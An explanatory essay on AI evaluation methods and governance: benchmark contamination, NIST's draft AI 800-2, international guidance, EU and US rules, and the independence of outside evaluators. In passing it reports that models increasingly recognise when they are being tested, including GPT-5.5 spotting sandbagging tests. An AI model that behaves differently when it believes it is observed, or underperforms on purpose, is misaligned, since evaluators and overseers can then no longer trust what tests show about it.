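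ISED recommends publishing some test questions and withholding the rest. Suppose a tester randomly splits 400 questions in half and publishes one half. If a later model scores 90% on the published half and 75% on the withheld half, the gap is about four standard errors, which strongly suggests contamination. ISED thinks testers need to withhold a large share, because developers can generate similar questions from the published ones. Since outsiders can't check the withheld questions, the organisation that holds them should have independent experts review the answer key.

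When a company wants to keep its harness private, Reed and colleagues suggest that it publish what it can and let an independent party examine the rest. But secrecy explains very little of what is missing from the public record. The output limit and the temperature are missing most often, and publishing them for a test such as GPQA Diamond would not reveal any questions or help anyone build a weapon.

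## Official guidance, legal requirements and independent testing

A documentation format can show what a tester left out, but it can't make anyone run a better test or publish an unwelcome result. Official guidance helps testers who want to test well but aren't sure how. Legal duties put pressure on developers who would otherwise skip the work, and outside testers can supply results that few people would believe if they came only from the developer.

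### NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and wrote them mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network's guidance, completed in July, still cites the January draft.

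The table below groups the practices by stage, drawing on a detailed comment on the draft from Princeton University.

| Stage | What the tester does | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks (practices 1.1 and 1.2) | Defines what to measure and why, then picks a benchmark that fits and considers the risk of contamination | Drawing a claim from a score that can't support it |
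| Implementation (2.1 to 2.4) | Designs the protocol, runs the evaluation, tracks the results and looks for bugs | Mistaking a bug or a difference in setup for a difference between models |
| Analysis and reporting (3.1 to 3.3) | Calculates the uncertainty, shares details and data, and qualifies the claims | Mistaking chance for progress |

In the first stage, the tester has to choose between measuring average and worst-case behaviour. Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 500 replies. Its average score is 99.8%, and a random sample of 100 questions would miss the problem 82% of the time. A tester interested in the worst case would search for the questions that trigger dangerous answers. NIST lists this as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments.

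NIST gives four principles for the second stage: comparability, external validity (here, whether a test resembles real use), cost control, and performance optimisation (NIST's term for elicitation). The principles can conflict. Finding the best prompt for each of ten models costs far more than using a single prompt, and it means the models are no longer compared under identical conditions. NIST also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which the tester varies a setting to see how much the score changes.

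The third stage covers variation in a model's answers and variation from the choice of test items, which NIST separates in AI 800-3. NIST warns that the resulting margin of error may leave out the effects of the prompt format and the test environment. It suggests publishing results for each item alongside the total, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

If OpenAI had followed these practices when it reported GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, readers would probably know the prompt, the effort setting and the number of trials. NIST's guide would have helped less in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI and ARC Prize knew how their harnesses differed and disagreed about which was fair. NIST offers no evidence that laboratories get more similar scores when they use the guide. It could test this by asking a dozen laboratories to evaluate the same model, half of them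 with the guide, and comparing the spread of scores in the two groups.

### Comments on the draft

The Princeton researchers commented on NIST's draft because of their work on the reliability of agents. They want NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. In the draft, the number of trials per item is a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers would require several trials, because a single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. They would also have testers ask agents how confident they are, which the draft doesn't include.

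They warn in their comment that faulty answer keys can distort a measure of confidence more than a measure of accuracy. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and states 90% confidence each time. If the key wrongly rejects 10 of its solutions, its measured accuracy falls to 80% and it looks overconfident by 10 points, although its confidence was correct. When the team removed tasks with known grading errors from tau-bench, almost all agents' predictability scores improved.

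The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society organisations raised a different objection. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports on a trial of the draft guidance in which NFHA had several language models recommend homes to buyers and looked for racial steering, the practice of directing buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. NFHA concluded that the most consequential decisions come in the first stage, when the tester decides what to measure.

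In an invented example, a model recommends homes to 100 white and 100 Black buyers with the same budgets and preferences. Every home is within budget and has the right number of bedrooms, so the model scores 100% for meeting the buyers' requirements. But 70 of the white buyers and only 40 of the Black buyers get recommendations near well-funded schools. This 30-point gap is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who didn't compare the groups would miss it, even with better error bars and a fully documented harness.

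In its letter, NFHA asks NIST to call for two tests wherever AI systems affect housing, lending, jobs or similar matters. One checks for disparate treatment, meaning different outputs for identical requests from people in different protected groups. The other checks for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group even without different treatment. NFHA also asks for advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

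NFHA's trial also supports its request for methods beyond automated benchmarks. People who checked the raw data by hand found made-up content and broken prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA worries that the company behind its grading model might withdraw the model, as happened with DRACO's original grader, and recommends having a replacement procedure ready. These additions are sensible, but the guide is voluntary, so NIST can only recommend them.

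### The International Network's guidance

The Network completed its first best-practice guide around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide builds on NIST's draft and is for third-party testers, especially those new to testing, who run existing automated benchmarks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offers a rule for what to keep the same when comparing models. Testers should always score every model with the same criteria and graders, but they should standardise prompts and settings only as far as the purpose of the test requires. To find out how models respond to a particular prompt, testers give them all that prompt, but to find out what each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each.

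This largely resolves the conflict between NIST's principles and agrees with OpenAI's playbook, but it doesn't specify how much effort each model should get. A tester who tries twenty prompts for one model and two for another has favoured the first, even if both are scored the same way. The Network asks testers to record every change they try and its effect, so a reader could at least notice the imbalance.

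Trying many prompts creates another problem, because the best-looking prompt may simply suit the questions used to choose it. The Network therefore recommends splitting a benchmark into three separate parts:

- a handful of items (2 to 5) for first experiments
- 70 to 80% of the items for tuning the prompt and settings
- the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score

On GPQA Diamond this would leave about 40 to 59 questions for the final score. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to between 5 and 6, which is too large to distinguish most leading models. The Network says the percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of items matters more. For GPQA, a tester could tune on the 250 questions outside the Diamond subset and keep all 198 Diamond questions for the final run. Those 250 questions are less reliable, but that matters less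 for choosing a prompt than for reporting a score.

The Network also advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This could catch faults like those that halved GLM-4.6's score with some providers. The guide does not discuss the risk that testers will look for bugs only when their score is below the developer's. They would then correct errors in only one direction, and their independent result would drift towards the developer's figure. Checking surprisingly good scores just as carefully would prevent this.

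The guide excludes agent tasks, red-teaming, human studies and the interpretation of results. Excluding agent tasks is a serious omission because the harness and budget matter most in those tasks. UK AISI says the Network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents. Because the guide doesn't cover interpretation, it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a well-measured result of 44% is too high.

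France's evaluation institute, INESIA, covers part of this gap in separate advice that UK AISI summarises. INESIA recommends that testers first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. This takes almost no effort and would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's risk ratings. UK AISI expects shared practices to make evaluations more comparable. That is plausible, but the members' earlier joint exercises ran into differences in translation and grading that written rules alone can't remove.

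### Newer drafts and ISO standards

NIST has since moved towards tests that organisations design for themselves. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. NIST calls the result a TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The public could comment until 6 October. Another draft, SP 2400-801, is about measuring how much AI helps people.

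A custom assessment should be more relevant to the organisation that builds it, but its results will be harder to compare with those of other organisations. A hospital and a tax office could make their results easier to compare by including a few identical tasks in both assessments, much as Epoch AI links benchmarks through models that have been tested on several of them.

In 2025, NIST also published an outline for a broader testing standard, intended as a framework for choosing suitable tests that would fit with current and future standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. A formal standard could eventually have more force than a guide, because buyers can write it into contracts. But the outline is an early step, and models change faster than standards usually do.

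### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. The code of practice describes one way to comply. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate, in the Network's words, "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility".

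Internal validity means the result is sound within the test. OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra lacked it because the company had misconfigured the test. External validity means results carry over from test conditions to the real world.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Developers that refuse must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. Under the Act's timetable, these duties took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to developers, so they don't require a newspaper, a buyer or an independent tester to evaluate a model well.

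These duties address a problem with voluntary guidance, which a company under commercial pressure can ignore. Their weakness is that they set no numerical thresholds for the three terms. The difference between Epoch AI's and OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond is clearly small enough to be due to chance, but a regulator would need a rule for less obvious cases. External validity is even harder to judge. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about settings beyond those tested. No developer can fully demonstrate external validity for a model that may recognise when it is being tested, so the Commission will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

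The code has a similar gap on outside testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. One company could offer a week with the public interface and another three months with the model's internal workings, and both could call it appropriate. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that such evaluators need, and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether the duties have improved evaluations.

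### The American voluntary framework

The United States has taken a less formal approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like one. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

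According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was still withholding details in early November. Outsiders therefore don't know which metrics the testers use or what score would cause concern. They can't judge whether the tests support the government's conclusions, and a buyer can't tell what it means for a model to have been tested. The tests may still be excellent, since the government can see models before release and has access to classified knowledge that private testers lack.

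There are good reasons to keep test questions about weapons secret, but the government could publish the number of tasks, the kind of ability tested and the rule for reaching a decision without revealing any questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

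The EU's published criteria are too vague to settle close cases, while the US criteria might be precise but are not public. An outsider cannot predict how a given score will affect a release under either system.

### Testing on withheld data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) tests submitted models on data that their developers haven't seen. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, testing takes place in a sequestered environment, which keeps the test data separate from training data. The programme began in July 2026 and opened for submissions in August. Its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

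Withholding the test data addresses contamination because developers can't train on the items and models can't look up the answers. A single tester can also use the same items, interface and scoring for every model, which removes many of the differences in method found in companies' launch tables. However, as with a shared harness, the interface may suit one model better than another.

Keeping the items secret means that only NIST and the people it trusts can look for faulty ones like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. NIST could reduce the risk of missing faulty items by publishing each set after replacing it.

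A hidden test also doesn't stop a developer from submitting many versions of a model and publicising only the best score, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. Limiting the number of attempts, or reporting the number beside the score, would help.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme, AITE, will grow in four phases, and that the first accepts only a limited number of outside models. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. NIST warns against reading too much into early results from so few datasets and tasks. AITE is well designed to address contamination, but we can learn almost nothing from three image tasks about how well an agent writes software or breaks into computers.

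Many companies will not give an unreleased model to an outside tester, and many testers don't want to send secret questions to a company's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tries to address both concerns with cryptographically secure computing environments. A double-blind test is meant to keep the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. If this works at scale, it could make tests with secret questions practical for the strongest closed models, though someone would still have to check that the questions are good.

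### Access for outside evaluators

A fixed test, even a secret one, covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Outside evaluators can also design new tests, question staff and examine a company's safeguards. This requires much more than a public interface, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

Developers have generally accepted outside testing on their own terms. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, endorses third-party assessments "where appropriate". It says they may help confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's expertise. That wording lets the developer decide when an assessment is appropriate, so it is a weak safeguard when the developer expects bad results.

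NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and no government regulation accompanies it for now. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and the company controls what they can see.

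Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to models, including white-box access to their internal workings, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. GPT-5.5, for example, often recognised Apollo's sandbagging tests as tests. Examining the model's internal workings might help show whether this recognition changed its answers, although the methods for doing so are still imperfect.

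Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that promised access leads to useful results. An evaluator could spend three months in a company's office reading thousands of internal documents and still produce little public evidence, if the company chose the documents or the final report can't describe the tests. Another evaluator with only the public interface might find a reliable way around the safeguards and publish enough for others to confirm it. Access makes better evidence possible, but readers still need to know what the evaluator tested, how, and what the company prevented.

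An open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out terms for evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum is a network of outside testing organisations. The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
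2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may black out material only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.
4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such results.
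5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The third condition matters most for turning access into evidence. The fourth may be the hardest to enforce, because a company can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason. The Forum presents embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside research.

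### How independent is an independent evaluator?

The Forum had already published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's *Governance* also calls AEF-1 a checklist. The open letter lists Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as early adopters. Their use of AEF-1 shows that evaluators can apply it, but not that it prevents bias.

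*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist has serious loopholes. One of its questions is whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". No question specifically covers a job someone left last month, a recent consulting contract or an offer of future work. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's planned share sale, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct answer to the question about current work was still "No".

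Another clause of AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the clause on control would not stop Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

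Neither example shows that anyone distorted a result. AEF-1 also has a general clause that tells evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, so a conscientious evaluator would mention talks about a job anyway. Bak-Coleman argues that a checklist should not depend on the evaluator being conscientious, and older fields already have rules that address this. The scientific journal PNAS asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations let a panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

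A 48-month disclosure rule would be an easy improvement to AEF-1. Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would have a bigger drawback, because people who have worked at these companies often know best where to look for problems. An evaluator could let them advise on the tests and leave the conclusions to colleagues without those ties.

Disclosure does little to reduce evaluators' dependence on companies for money and future access. An evaluator that needs a company to invite it back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody on the team has worked there. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common assessment fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and insufficient. A pooled fund would make it harder for one company to punish its own evaluator. But under the proposal, the Frontier Model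 Forum would bring the founding members together, so the fund would need managers whom the companies could not replace. Each company would still control access to its models unless a law or contract required it to grant access.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Even a fully independent evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence of what companies did with outside findings. It collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings about leading models. It classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

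Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as adding a safeguard, changing the model or restricting access, and explicitly credited the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

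The 86% figure is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid advertising it, or fix it in the next model without saying who found it. Deciding which responses were proportionate also required judgment. But an unexplained fix doesn't help a regulator or buyer who needs to know whether the danger remains, so the result is still strong evidence that outside evaluation lacks visible follow-up.

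The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A simple version would give a company 60 days to describe a fix for each significant finding or explain why none is necessary. The evaluator would then repeat the original test on the updated model and publish both scores.
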